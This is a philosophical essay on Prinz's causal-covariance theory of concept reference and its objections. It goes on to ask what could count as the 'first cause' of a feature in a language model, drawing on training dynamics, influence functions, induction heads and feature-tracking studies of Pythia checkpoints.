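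Even if tangerines activated John's concept in every nearby world, Prinz's other condition would exclude them, because no tangerine caused him to form it. The same reasoning excluded viceroys from MONARCH, where the result seemed right. The only obvious difference is that the girl who can't recognise a viceroy has seen very few of them, whereas John eats tangerines all the time. Anyone who thinks that she is mistaken about viceroys but he isn't mistaken about tangerines must believe that later encounters affect what a concept refers to, which Prinz's two conditions don't allow.

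Jewellers use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look similar but differ in their chemistry. Most people get their concept JADE from other people, and Prinz calls such a concept deferential because its content comes from the people who passed it on. He points out on pages 254 and 255 that a deferential concept can have several incipient causes, because it comes from a whole community. Some members met jadeite and others met nephrite, so JADE refers to both.

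Artiga finds the suggestion creative but notes that it doesn't work for someone who acquired a concept alone. Under Prinz's condition, a hermit who first picked up a piece of nephrite would have a concept of nephrite, however much jadeite she collected later. Artiga agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that concepts can be ambiguous without language, so he doesn't think a community should be necessary. The complaint is fair, but it adds little to the problem of the two trees, and a theory that counted later encounters would solve both.

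### Swampman

In a 1987 story by Donald Davidson, lightning produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person, which walks home and talks about the dog. Swampman has no earlier encounters, so no dog has ever affected it, and a theory that requires a causal history implies that it isn't thinking about the dog. Many people feel that it must be, since it does everything the original person would have done.

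As Artiga reads Prinz, the covariance condition was meant to help with Swampman. Because Swampman's brain is like the original person's, a dog would activate the same state in both, so Swampman's DOG covaries with dogs from the start. But no dog was its incipient cause, so it fails Prinz's other condition. Artiga concludes that by adding the incipient-cause condition, Prinz undermined one of the main reasons for having the covariance condition.

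Prinz replies that Swampman's concepts have nominal content, which requires no history. Its concept DOG detects things with a certain shape, smell and bark. This is enough to explain why it can tell a dog from a cat and why it goes to the cupboard where the lead is. The concept lacks real content, which would make Swampman's thoughts true of dogs and false of other things that look like dogs.

For a newly made Swampman, this seems right. If lightning produced a duplicate of Oscar in a place equally far from Earth and Twin Earth, the duplicate's concept WATER would respond equally well to H2O and XYZ. It is hard to think of anything that would make the concept refer to one rather than the other, so assigning it either referent would be arbitrary.

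Prinz's reply is less satisfactory for an older Swampman. Suppose it goes home and lives with the dog for ten years. The dog didn't form Swampman's concept DOG, because the lightning already had. The same things would still activate the concept, so it hasn't been transformed either. Strictly applied, Prinz's condition implies that Swampman still can't use the concept to think about the dog it lives with. Papineau's exception would give a more sensible result, since by now most of what Swampman knows about dogs comes from a real one.

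### Monarchs, butterflies and looks

The indeterminacy objection concerns the other condition. Artiga argues that, on Prinz's theory, MONARCH refers to monarchs, butterflies and insects, because every monarch is also a butterfly and an insect. Prinz replies on page 242 that butterflies in general don't activate the concept. This rules out kinds that are too broad, but not kinds that are too narrow, such as female monarchs.

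Artiga then looks for a better answer on Prinz's behalf by generalising Prinz's tests for kinds, appearances and individuals. For any two candidates X and Y that meet both of Prinz's conditions, Artiga considers the nearest worlds in which the thinker has C and Xs are not Ys.

- If Xs still activate C in those worlds, C represents X and not Y.
- If Xs do not activate C in those worlds, C does not represent X.

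To test whether John's concept is of butterflies or of monarchs, for example, we consider worlds in which the butterflies are not monarchs. If those butterflies don't activate the concept, it isn't a concept of butterflies.

Artiga thinks that even this improved version fails, because people make mistakes in other worlds too. In some worlds where butterflies are not monarchs, a few of them will fool John and activate his concept, while in others none will, so the test gives no stable answer. Prinz can set mistakes aside in the actual world by appealing to the first cause, but he can't in the other worlds, where something else may have formed the concept. Artiga also doesn't think it would help to ask what activates the concept most of the time, because viceroys and toy butterflies might activate it often and systematically.

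This objection doesn't seem fatal. Prinz's condition is about Xs in general, and we can read the improved test the same way. A few viceroys in John's garden don't make it true that butterflies in general activate his concept, because blues and cabbage whites still don't activate it. The concept doesn't refer to viceroys either, since no viceroy was its incipient cause. The improved test also handles the female monarchs. In worlds where the monarchs aren't female, they still activate the concept, so it refers to monarchs, not only to females.

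The test has more serious trouble with appearances. Artiga says we should compare monarchs with monarch-looking things by considering worlds in which monarchs look different. He also says we must individuate the concept narrowly, by what is inside the thinker's head. But if John's stored template has to stay the same, blue monarchs won't activate it, while anything with the familiar orange and black pattern will. By the improved test, MONARCH then refers to the look and not to the species. Prinz can avoid this only by letting the template change from world to world, as he does with the pale wildebeests.

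Papineau distinguishes the candidates without looking at other worlds. Two people might store the same template of a bird, and be disposed to recognise the same birds, while one is thinking about that particular bird and the other about its species. This is a problem for Prinz's test for individuals, which depends on how many identical-looking objects would activate the concept. Papineau finds the difference in the information each person is disposed to carry forward. If the bird has a missing claw, someone thinking about that bird will expect the claw to be missing next time. Someone thinking about the species won't, but might expect the next bird to eat seeds because this one did.

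He compares the template to a form with slots for certain kinds of information. For example, a concept of a metal has a slot for its melting point but none for the shape of the sample, and a concept of a person has a slot for the languages they speak but none for the colour of their shirt. The slots determine what sort of thing the concept is about, and the origin usually determines which thing of that sort it is.

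The same idea helps explain the monarch case. If John learns that a monarch's caterpillars eat milkweed, he may expect the same of the next monarch but not of the next cabbage white. That makes much more sense if his concept is about a species than if it is about all butterflies or an orange and black pattern. Papineau still has to explain what gives a template its function, which is a large task. But his account gives Prinz a reason to keep the first cause in his theory while relying less on what would happen if butterflies looked different.

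### Does covariance presuppose meaning?

Artiga's last objection applies to Fodor as well as to Prinz. Artiga asks why trees would activate TREE in nearby worlds. A plausible explanation is that TREE means tree. If so, Prinz's account is circular, because he uses the facts about nearby worlds to explain what TREE means.

Artiga supports this with a general point that claims about what would have happened depend on facts about the actual world. For example, the claim that Romney would have become president if Obama had lost the election is true because of facts such as who the candidates were and how elections work. The claims about TREE must also depend on actual facts, and Artiga suspects that these include facts about meaning. Unless Prinz says which other facts they depend on, he hasn't shown that his theory explains content in purely natural terms.

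Prinz is in a better position to do this than Fodor, because he says what concepts consist of. Someone who has TREE has stored perceptions of trunks, branches and leaves. A slightly taller tree would reflect light in much the same way, the resulting image would match the stored perceptions, and TREE would become active. We can explain this without mentioning what TREE means, just as we can explain why smoke from a different kind of toast would set off the kitchen alarm.

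The explanation fails for pale wildebeests and grey gold, because they wouldn't match the perceptions we have stored. It is circular to reply that the thinker would have learned to recognise them by other signs because her concept is of wildebeests or gold, so Artiga's charge is correct here.

Prinz could respond by identifying concepts by their origins, which would also help with another of Artiga's cases from 2012. John wins the lottery, cancels a trip to Morocco and goes to China, where he forms a concept of an exotic fruit. In the nearby worlds he doesn't win, so he goes to Morocco as planned and forms a concept of a different fruit. If the two are the same concept, the Chinese fruit fails to activate it in the nearby worlds, so John has no concept of the fruit in front of him.

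Prinz's natural reply is that the two concepts are different, and Artiga asks what makes them different. Their origins might, because a different fruit caused each one. Their reference can't be used to tell them apart, because it is what we are trying to work out, and neither can their role in John's thinking, because he makes the same inferences and does the same things in each case. If origins can identify concepts, the Moroccan concept is irrelevant and the counterexample fails.

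This reply avoids the circle, but it makes Prinz's covariation condition depend on his incipient-cause condition, although he presents the two as separate requirements. We would have to know a concept's first cause before we could ask what the concept covaries with, so any doubt about whether first causes matter would be a doubt about both conditions.

### A dog that only looks like a Great Dane

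Rice (2013), in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, argues that Prinz's conditions make the reference of many concepts too narrow. Alice, for example, has only met Great Danes. Her stored perceptions are all of very large dogs, so a Chihuahua is unlikely to activate any of them. Her concept therefore covaries with Great Danes, not with dogs in general. The first-cause condition can't widen its reference, because it can only remove candidates. Someone who has met many breeds faces a similar problem whenever the proxytype in use resembles a Great Dane. That person is thinking about dogs, but the active representation would respond only to some of them.

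Prinz had suggested an answer in 2005, comparing all of someone's stored representations of dogs to a file. A representation of a Pomeranian may not respond to a sheepdog, but the representations in the file together respond to dogs of every sort. Each item in the file refers to whatever the file as a whole reliably detects. This would also deal with the fox image in Cain's dog network, which would refer to dogs because it belongs to the dog file.

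Rice has two objections. First, only some part of the file becomes active at any one time, so he doubts that anything covaries with dogs in general. This doubt seems excessive. A fire station reliably responds to fires even though only some of its crews go out each time. Similarly, the activation of some part or other of the file can covary with dogs.

His second objection is stronger. Even if the file covaries with dogs, Prinz hasn't explained how a single image gets its reference from the file. A thing doesn't normally acquire content just by coming from something else that has it, and nothing Prinz says rules out that the image refers to the file itself. Prinz could reply that each image can call up the others and that the thinker draws the same conclusions from all of them. But he would then be explaining content partly by a concept's role in thought, which neither of his two conditions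 mentions.

The file also doesn't help Alice, because everything in her file came from Great Danes. Perhaps we should accept that her concept refers only to Great Danes for the time being. Let V again contain the kinds that would activate her concept, and H the kinds to which its incipient cause belonged:

V = {Great Danes}

H = {Great Danes, dogs, mammals, animals}

Now suppose that a friend introduces her to Chihuahuas, terriers and spaniels, and she adds them to the same file. Eventually dogs in general would activate the concept:

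V = {Great Danes, Chihuahuas, terriers, spaniels, dogs}

H stays the same because the past hasn't changed. Great Danes and dogs are now in both sets, and Artiga's improved test selects dogs, since dogs that aren't Great Danes still activate the concept. So the concept now refers to dogs, although it has acquired no new first cause.

So learning can still affect reference after someone has acquired a concept, but the first cause limits how far. Alice's concept could widen to cover dogs, or even mammals, because the first Great Dane was both. It could not come to refer to lizards without a transformation, however many lizards she added to the file. If Prinz insists that every change in covariance is a transformation, the limit disappears, because each new stage brings its own first causes. On the narrower rule, the limit holds as long as Great Danes would still activate the concept.

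## What could count as the first cause of a feature in a language model?

Alice's concept could widen from Great Danes to dogs because the animal that led her to form it belonged to both kinds. If the same reasoning applies to a language model, what a feature can come to be about depends on what led it to form. In Prinz's examples, the cause is easy to identify because it is something the thinker was looking at, such as a monarch, an alligator or an orange. A model trained only on text never sees such things, and no single event gives it a feature. Its features form through a long series of small changes to its weights, so to identify what caused them, we need to know how those changes add up.

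### How do passages of text build a feature?

The training program works through the text in batches. Along with the penalty for each text token, it computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight, which shows how fast the penalty would grow if that weight grew. In the simplest version of training, the program then moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction to the average gradient:

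new weights = old weights − (η/N)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here N is the number of text tokens in the batch, g₁ is the gradient for the first token, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each text token contributes a change to the weights, and the update is the sum of these changes. Some of them cancel, because a change that improves the prediction of one token can worsen the prediction of another. At the end of training, the weights equal their random starting values plus all the changes from every batch. These changes aren't independent, because the program calculates each gradient from weights that earlier batches have already changed.

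A toy case shows how much a single passage matters. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, u, the strength of an internal unit's response to the word "dog". After "dog", the model gives "barks" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Since u starts at 0, p starts at one half. We arbitrarily count the unit as a dog feature once u reaches 1. Every batch contains the same 100 passages in which "barks" follows "dog", and the learning rate η is 1. The penalty for each passage is −log p, so each passage raises u by (1 − p)/100 per batch. We can then delete some passages, leave everything else alone (including the division by 100), and train again.

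| Passages left in each batch | u after one update | u after two | u after three | When u reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 1.171 | third update |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.870 | 1.162 | third update |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.469 | 0.661 | sixth update |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Deleting any one passage makes almost no difference. Deleting half of them delays the feature, and only deleting all of them prevents it. It is therefore unclear whether any particular passage caused the feature.

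The philosopher Ned Hall argues in *2 concepts of causation* that "cause" covers two different relations. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. One event produces another if it helps to bring it about. In the toy case, each passage helps to produce the feature, but the feature depends only on the collection, not on any single passage. If we counted a unit with u = 1.162 as a different feature from one with u = 1.171, the feature would depend on every passage. But by that standard nearly every feature in a real model would depend on nearly every text token in its training, so we couldn't use dependence to identify the causes specific to a dog feature.

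Prinz's condition makes more sense as a claim about production, because it concerns what actually formed a concept, even if something else could have formed it. On this reading, all 100 passages are incipient causes of the toy feature, just as several monarchs can be incipient causes of one concept.

Real training involves far more pushes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of language models for research on how models change during training. Each update used 2,097,152 text tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048). The first billion text tokens took about 477 updates, and the full run of about 300 billion took 143,000. The team saved checkpoints at the random start, after updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 updates. So even checkpoints one update apart, such as the random start and the one after the first update, have more than two million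 pushes between them.

Pythia's training also used Adam, a more complicated rule than the one above. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients and rescales each weight's step according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been. The gradients still add up inside the average, but the rescaling depends on all of them together, so we can't divide an update exactly into a share for each text token.

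### Building a feature and activating it

In Prinz's examples, the thing that leads someone to form a concept is usually also the first thing they apply it to, as the monarch on the milkweed was for the girl. In a language model, these can be two different things, and it is easy to look for the wrong one.

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the distinction with a friend's garage door, which opens by itself on a warm day. The heat is the triggering cause. It bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat is wired to the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.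 Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

Typing "my dog is asleep" into a finished model activates its dog feature but doesn't change the weights, so the typed sentence is a triggering cause. The structuring causes are whatever gave the model the weights that make it respond this way. Prinz's condition is about what created the concept, so for a feature we should look for structuring causes. Researchers usually label a feature by listing the passages that activate it most strongly, but this method finds only triggering causes.

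The first activation would be an especially bad guide to what a feature represents. Before training, the weights are random, so any passage produces some activity in most directions, including the one that later becomes the dog feature. If the first passage in the first batch was a recipe for lentil soup, then that recipe was the first thing to activate the direction, even though the feature is not about soup.

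A passage can also help build a feature without activating the finished feature. Suppose that halfway through its formation the dog feature also responds to cats, which leads the model to expect barking in a passage about a cat. The training update from that passage weakens the response to cats, and so helps turn the direction into a dog feature. On Prinz's condition, cats or the word "cat" would then be among the feature's incipient causes. This isn't a serious problem, because the finished feature doesn't respond to them, so they fail the covariance condition. But it does mean that the history of a feature contains many more kinds of thing than the history of MONARCH.

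Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of something else. The person who connected a thermostat to a heater, for example, triggered their becoming connected. So whether a cause counts as structuring depends on which effect we want to explain. In training, a passage triggers a tokening and, moments later, an update that helps to structure every later tokening. The passage can be both sorts of cause, as the monarch was, but it has a claim to be a first cause of the feature only because of the update.

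### Is the random start a first cause?

The earliest candidate is the set of random starting weights, which certainly affect the result. With different ones, the dog feature would probably lie in a different direction, and perhaps the model would divide up the subject of dogs differently. But the starting weights don't meet Prinz's first condition, because they are never part of the model's input and the feature's activity doesn't covary with them.

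The random weights also raise a subtler problem, since some responses exist before any training. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found features that responded to a single text token in the untrained checkpoint of a Pythia model. This isn't very surprising, because a model starts with a separate random list of numbers for each text token. A direction close to the list for "century" will therefore respond to "century" before any training passage could have caused it to.

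It therefore resembles an innate concept, which is an awkward case for a theory of first causes. If babies are born with a representation of faces, no face they have seen led them to form it. Prinz allows for exceptions, and someone with his general view could say a few things about this case.

They could extend the history back through evolution, so that the representation refers to faces because faces in our ancestors' surroundings explain why babies have it. The random weights have no such history, but the list of text tokens does. Biderman and colleagues used a list that a program had compiled from the Pile, the collection of English text on which they also trained the models. Such programs start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, so "dog" gets its own entry only if those letters occur together often enough in the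 text. If this is the counterpart of evolution, it connects the untrained response with a common string of letters, and only very indirectly with dogs.

They could instead drop the historical condition for innate representations and rely on covariance, with much the same result. The untrained response would remain if dogs looked different, but if English speakers had called dogs "hunds", the entry for "dog" would have become active on different passages or might not have existed.

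Or they could say that an innate representation has only nominal content until experience gives it something to refer to. Prinz gave this answer for Swampman, and it seems the best one here too. Drawing a model's initial weights at random is much more like the lightning that created Swampman than like evolution, because nothing selected the weights for their ability to detect anything. On this view, the untrained response detects a text token without yet referring to one, and any first cause has to come from training.

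### Can a pattern in the text be a first cause?

Particular text tokens are the most literal candidates. Each occurrence of "dog" has a definite place in the training text, and training on it changed the weights. We could even look for the earliest occurrences in Pythia's training, because Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that reconstructs each batch.

We wouldn't find a single first occurrence, though. More than two million text tokens of English very probably include "dog" many times, and the program adds up all the pushes in a batch before it changes any weights, so no occurrence in the batch comes before another in any way that affects the model. There is also some evidence that an early position in training isn't a special advantage. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect the chance that a model would memorise it. Memorising a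 passage is different from forming a feature, but if early passages had an unusually strong effect on a model, we might have expected to see it here.

Since no particular occurrence is necessary, the cause might instead be a regularity, such as the fact that "barks" follows "dog" unusually often. In the toy case, the feature depends on this regularity in a way that it doesn't depend on any one passage. But Prinz requires that *an X* caused the concept, and it isn't obvious that a regularity can be an X.

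Part of the difficulty is whether a regularity can cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes several views about what kinds of thing can cause a particular effect. On one popular view, causes are events, and a regularity spread over billions of words isn't an event. On other views, causes are facts or the values of variables. It is a fact that "barks" follows "dog" unusually often, and how often it does so is a variable with a definite value. On either of these views, the regularity could have caused the feature.

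The more serious difficulty is that the same X has to meet both of Prinz's conditions. Xs must have formed the feature and must also activate it, but a regularity across the whole corpus never activates a feature. When someone types a sentence about a dog, the model receives that sentence as input, not the statistics of the Pile, which shaped the weights earlier, during training.

We can solve this by letting the Xs be *instances* of the pattern, such as a sentence in which "barks" follows "dog". Many instances helped to build the feature, and other instances activate it now. An instance is as particular as a butterfly, so this version meets both conditions. But an instance of one pattern is also an instance of others, and this brings back the qua problem. "The dog barks at the postman" contains the word "dog", a noun followed by a verb, a remark about an animal and a remark about a delivery.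 All of these belong in H, the set of kinds to which the feature's incipient causes belonged. Only the covariance condition can remove some of them, and applying it requires evidence about what activates the finished feature.

### Do dogs belong in the history?

The remaining candidate is whatever led people to write the text. For example, a dog barked at a postman, its owner complained about it online, and years later the complaint ended up in a training batch. The dog is a cause of the complaint, and training on the complaint changed the weights. Prinz's condition sets no limit on how far an incipient cause can be from the concept, so dogs seem to belong in H as well.

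An important difference from the butterfly case is that other people's thoughts come between the dog and the push. This leaves open whether a feature can take over the reference of those people's words, as a deferential concept does. Dogs are a distant cause of the push, but the fact that they bark also explains why "barks" follows "dog" so often.

We can weigh this using Dretske's theory of representation. By 1988 he had stopped relying on a learning period alone and held that an internal state gets its content when an animal's learning recruits it to control behaviour. Lockery and Stich describe his example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, meaning that it reliably accompanies the light. Because pressing the lever brings food only when that state is active, the state comes to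 cause presses. It then represents the light, because the fact that it indicated the light explains why it came to cause presses.

Training similarly strengthens a feature's effect on the model's predictions when this lowers the penalty. But the feature may have indicated several things when training first strengthened its effect, since, as Lockery and Stich point out, one thing can indicate several others. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, in a dry place, that it rained a lot that year. An early dog feature may indicate both that the word "dog" has just appeared and that somebody was writing about a dog.

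The penalty gives us a reason to pick the word as the first cause, because it depends only on which text token comes next. A page of random letters that happened to contain "dog barks" repeatedly would strengthen the feature just as well as the complaint about the postman did. Dogs explain why there were so many suitable passages, but the same passages would have strengthened the feature equally without them. Dogs are still part of the causal history, just as the friend's wish to let the dog out is still relevant to the garage door. But the way training works gives us no reason to prefer dogs to the word as the first cause.

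### How can researchers trace a feature to its training data?

Researchers can estimate how much a passage contributed to some property of a model without training the model again. The standard tool is the *influence function*, which comes from statistics. Let f measure the property, such as how strongly a feature responds to a test passage, and suppose that training gave slightly more weight to a passage z. At a minimum of the average penalty, the gradients of all the passages cancel out. The extra weight upsets the balance, and the minimum moves to a new place nearby. The effect on f, per unit of extra weight, is

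influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

In this formula, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the penalty on z, and ∇f shows which changes to the weights would increase f. H describes how sharply the average penalty curves in each direction, and dividing by it accounts for the weights moving less in directions where the penalty curves sharply. Without H, the formula would only measure whether training on z pushes the weights in the direction that strengthens the feature.

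The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but features form long before that. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore use a different measure in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They take many slightly altered versions of a checkpoint's weights and check whether the penalties on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one example should help with the other. This measure can be calculated at any checkpoint, so it can help in the search for a feature's first causes.

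One test used a small network that learned which properties belong to various animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved its performance on the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but worsened it once the network moved on to telling mammals from birds.

Lee and colleagues checked this by removing one item at a time and retraining, and the effects changed over time in a similar way. They also removed items for short periods, and the removal had the largest effect when the item's estimated influence was greatest. So a cause that helps at the start can hinder later. Removing one item changed the results because this network had only a few items to learn from, whereas most subjects in a language model's training text have thousands of near-copies that could replace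 a missing item.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) removed data from the training of small but real language models. They studied *induction heads*, components that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Zelda Quimby" appears in a text and "Zelda" appears again later, an induction head uses the earlier mention to raise the probability of "Quimby". Induction heads are components of the model rather than directions in its activity, so they aren't features in the sense used here. But they form during training, as features do, and they are easy to measure.

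They trained four Pythia models with between 14 million and 160 million weights, and estimated each training sequence's influence on one induction head in each model. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from updates 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the 100,000 with the most influence. Then they trained again with the gradients of the chosen sequences set to zero, so those sequences contributed nothing to the weight updates. The induction heads formed later or more weakly. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect, and repeating the influential ones made the heads form sooner.

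But all the versions eventually reached similar scores. The head still developed even when Chen and colleagues deleted a random 95% of the sequences from the period when it was forming. They conclude that its eventual formation is a "collective property" of the training data. We would expect this from the toy case, although Adam's rescaling may be part of the reason, since a much smaller total push doesn't necessarily mean a much smaller step.

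The timing results are also evidence against a single decisive moment. Influential sequences were spread evenly over the training period, and replacing those from one stretch of training with those from earlier or later stretches also worked. Lee and colleagues, however, found that extra weight on repeated patterns speeds up the formation of induction heads more when added as the heads are just starting to form than when added earlier. The two results are compatible because a pattern's effect depends on the state of the model at that point in training, but one good instance of the pattern is about as useful as another.

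The influential sequences are hard to connect with anything outside the text. They include mathematical typesetting code, computer files with long repeated blocks, and a string that repeats "Aczg". Chen and colleagues also had another language model describe the patterns in the most influential sequences and write programs to generate new examples. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score in all four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. No person wrote those examples about anything, so for induction heads, instances of a textual pattern are a sufficient cause, and we don't need to look for one outside the text.

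That is good evidence about a component whose only function is to copy repeated text, but it doesn't justify assuming the same of a dog feature. The history of the induction heads also has gaps. In the smallest model, the first 1,000 updates weren't scored, although they involved about 2.1 billion text tokens. The method also counts only direct effects on the head. An induction head relies on an earlier component that keeps track of the previous text token, so whatever built that component is also part of the head's causal history.

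Chen and colleagues only list the most influential passages for features found by sparse autoencoders. They traced one feature in a Pythia model with 70 million weights to mathematical notation and another to line breaks, but they didn't retrain the model without those passages. Biderman and colleagues did retrain Pythia models, changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones for the last 7% or 21% of training, and this reduced gender bias on a test. But they measured the models' behaviour rather than their features, and a change so late in training can't show what first formed a feature.

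None of these experiments deletes passages about dogs and then looks for a dog feature. Deleting all such passages wouldn't tell us much, because it would remove both the word "dog" and the influence of real dogs. A better experiment would remove only the parts of the training updates that come from predicting or reading the word "dog", and keep the passages about spaniels, leads and barking. If a dog feature still formed, occurrences of "dog" could not be among its first causes.

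## What do features respond to at the earliest checkpoints?

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence about a feature's first causes comes from saved checkpoints. If a dog feature responds only to the text token "dog" soon after it forms, occurrences of that token are the obvious candidates. If it also responds to mentions of spaniels, leashes and barking at that stage, the word "dog" alone is very unlikely to have formed it.

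### Frequencies and word pairs come first

Researchers can learn about early checkpoints without looking inside the model by comparing its predictions with simple statistics of the training text. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words, so 1-gram statistics are how often each word occurs, and 2-gram statistics are how often one word follows another. A model that had learned only word frequencies would give "barks" the same low probability after "the dog" as after "the lentil", while one that had also learned word pairs would give it a higher probability after "dog".

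Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, made this comparison for 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using sequences of up to five words. The models' predictions matched word frequencies most closely at first, then word pairs, then increasingly long sequences. The match with shorter sequences got worse as the match with longer ones improved.

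The order of learning was the same in three network designs, including the transformer, which most current language models use. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three on the same passages in the same sequence, the predictions of any two correlated at 0.93 or more from about the 80th update on. This suggests that what a model learns first depends much more on the text than on its random start or its design.

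They also scored how close each word was in meaning to the words before it. The models' predictions began to correlate with this score within the first 10 to 100 updates. At least some of this early correlation may have been due to word frequency rather than sensitivity to subject matter, because one version of the score correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69.

Michaelov and colleagues trace the general pattern back to work from 2016. *Stagewise development in neural networks* describes it in a small language model that learned word pairs, then longer sequences, and then formed induction heads.

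*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how models learn to compare things, such as the areas of two countries. In controlled experiments, the very uneven frequency of names in text produced a phase in which models ranked things by how often their names occurred. A model in this phase would probably rank Canada above Mongolia, correctly, because people write about Canada more often, but it would also rank Switzerland above Mongolia. A correct answer about the world is therefore not yet evidence that anything inside the model represents the world. The paper also follows models with 1 to 32 billion weights trained on ordinary text, although the smaller ones never reliably learned the task.

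*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) shows that later checkpoints don't always generalise better. One test gave models with 7 to 70 billion weights examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked negative. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following the examples and relying on memorised patterns. In one model with 32 billion weights, the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised consistently better than the one at 4.9 trillion.

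All of this concerns what models predict. Two models could give "barks" the same probability through quite different internal computations, so we have to look inside them to find out what their features respond to.

### Following a feature through training

Training changes a model's internal activity, so a direction that represents a feature at update 1,000 may no longer represent one at update 2,000. Following a feature requires a rule for deciding which direction, if any, represents it at the next checkpoint.

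A crosscoder's rule is that the same feature responds to the same passages. It approximates the activity at each checkpoint c as

h_c ≈ b_c + f₁d₁,c + f₂d₂,c + … + fₙdₙ,c

Each checkpoint has its own directions d, but the strengths f are the same for all of them. Training the crosscoder minimises

loss = Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i‖d_i,c‖

where ĥ_c is the crosscoder's approximation of h_c. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, there is one penalty for errors and another for strengths, but here the length of a feature's direction multiplies its strength. The crosscoder therefore saves on the penalty by shrinking a feature's direction at any checkpoint where the feature does little. The length of d_i,c therefore indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c.

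If a direction in the model gradually went from responding to the word "dog" to responding to all canines, the crosscoder could not show this as one feature changing, because a feature's strength on a given input has to be the same at every checkpoint. It would have to use two features, one that fades and one that grows. In Prinz's terms, the method treats any substantial change in what a feature covaries with as a transformation.

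Xu and colleagues use a different rule, which is closer to descent. They train a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting each one from the finished autoencoder for the checkpoint before. Feature 4,000 at one checkpoint therefore counts as the same feature as feature 4,000 at the previous one, even if it now responds to different things. They also ran the process backwards from the final checkpoint, and the features developed in much the same way, so the general pattern doesn't depend on which end they started from.

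### What does an untrained model respond to?

Xu and colleagues distinguish *token-level* features, which respond mainly to one text token, such as "century", from *concept-level* features, which respond to several tokens with related meanings. Their example of a concept-level feature is one for user authentication, which activates on both the word "authentication" and the code "getRole()".

They describe three phases in a Pythia model with 410 million weights. At random initialisation and shortly afterwards, features are either token-level or show no recognisable pattern. In the middle phase, concept-level features begin to form. In the last phase, both kinds stabilise. Some token-level features last throughout training, while others shift to a different token or broaden into a concept. Some features that began as noise come to respond to a particular word or topic.

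To put numbers on this, Xu and colleagues took the occurrences of text tokens that activated a feature most strongly at the *final* checkpoint, typically 25 of them. They then ran earlier checkpoints on the same passages and measured how alike the model's activity was across those occurrences. Their progress measure for a feature at checkpoint t is

M(t) = average similarity among the chosen occurrences − average similarity among random ones

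Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Token-level features had high similarity from the start. Concept-level features started lower, rose gradually and then levelled off. Features for different forms of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilizing", were mostly in between.

The starting scores are weaker evidence than they appear that features begin with text tokens and acquire concepts later, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an untrained model's activity on a text token is that token's random starting list of numbers plus a contribution from the surrounding words that is half as large and points in an unrelated direction each time. Two occurrences of the same text token then have a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and two different text tokens have a similarity of about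 0. The starting score for 25 occurrences, which form 300 pairs, therefore depends only on how many of those pairs share a text token.

| The 25 chosen occurrences | Pairs with the same text token | M before any training |
|---|---|---|
| "century" 25 times | 300 | 0.80 |
| one word form 10 times, another 15 times | 150 | 0.40 |
| five text tokens, 5 times each | 50 | 0.13 |
| 25 different text tokens | 0 | 0 |

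The calculation produces the same order that Xu and colleagues found at the start, with token-level features first, then word forms, then broader concepts, even though no feature has formed in it. The order comes from sorting the occurrences by what the *finished* model does with them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that repeated pairs inflate the scores for word endings.

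Choosing the examples at the end of training also excludes features that existed at update 500 but had disappeared by then, so the measure can't show what typical early features responded to. The autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained on the untrained checkpoint are better evidence for that, although the token-level features they find may only reflect the random lists.

The rise in the scores of concept-level features is more informative. The passages stay the same throughout, so if the activity on "authentication" and "getRole()" becomes more alike, training must have caused the change. The earliest scores still need careful interpretation. In one small GPT-2 model, the activity on all passages became almost identical for a short time early in training. Random occurrences were then as similar as the chosen ones, so the measure fell to nearly zero for every feature.

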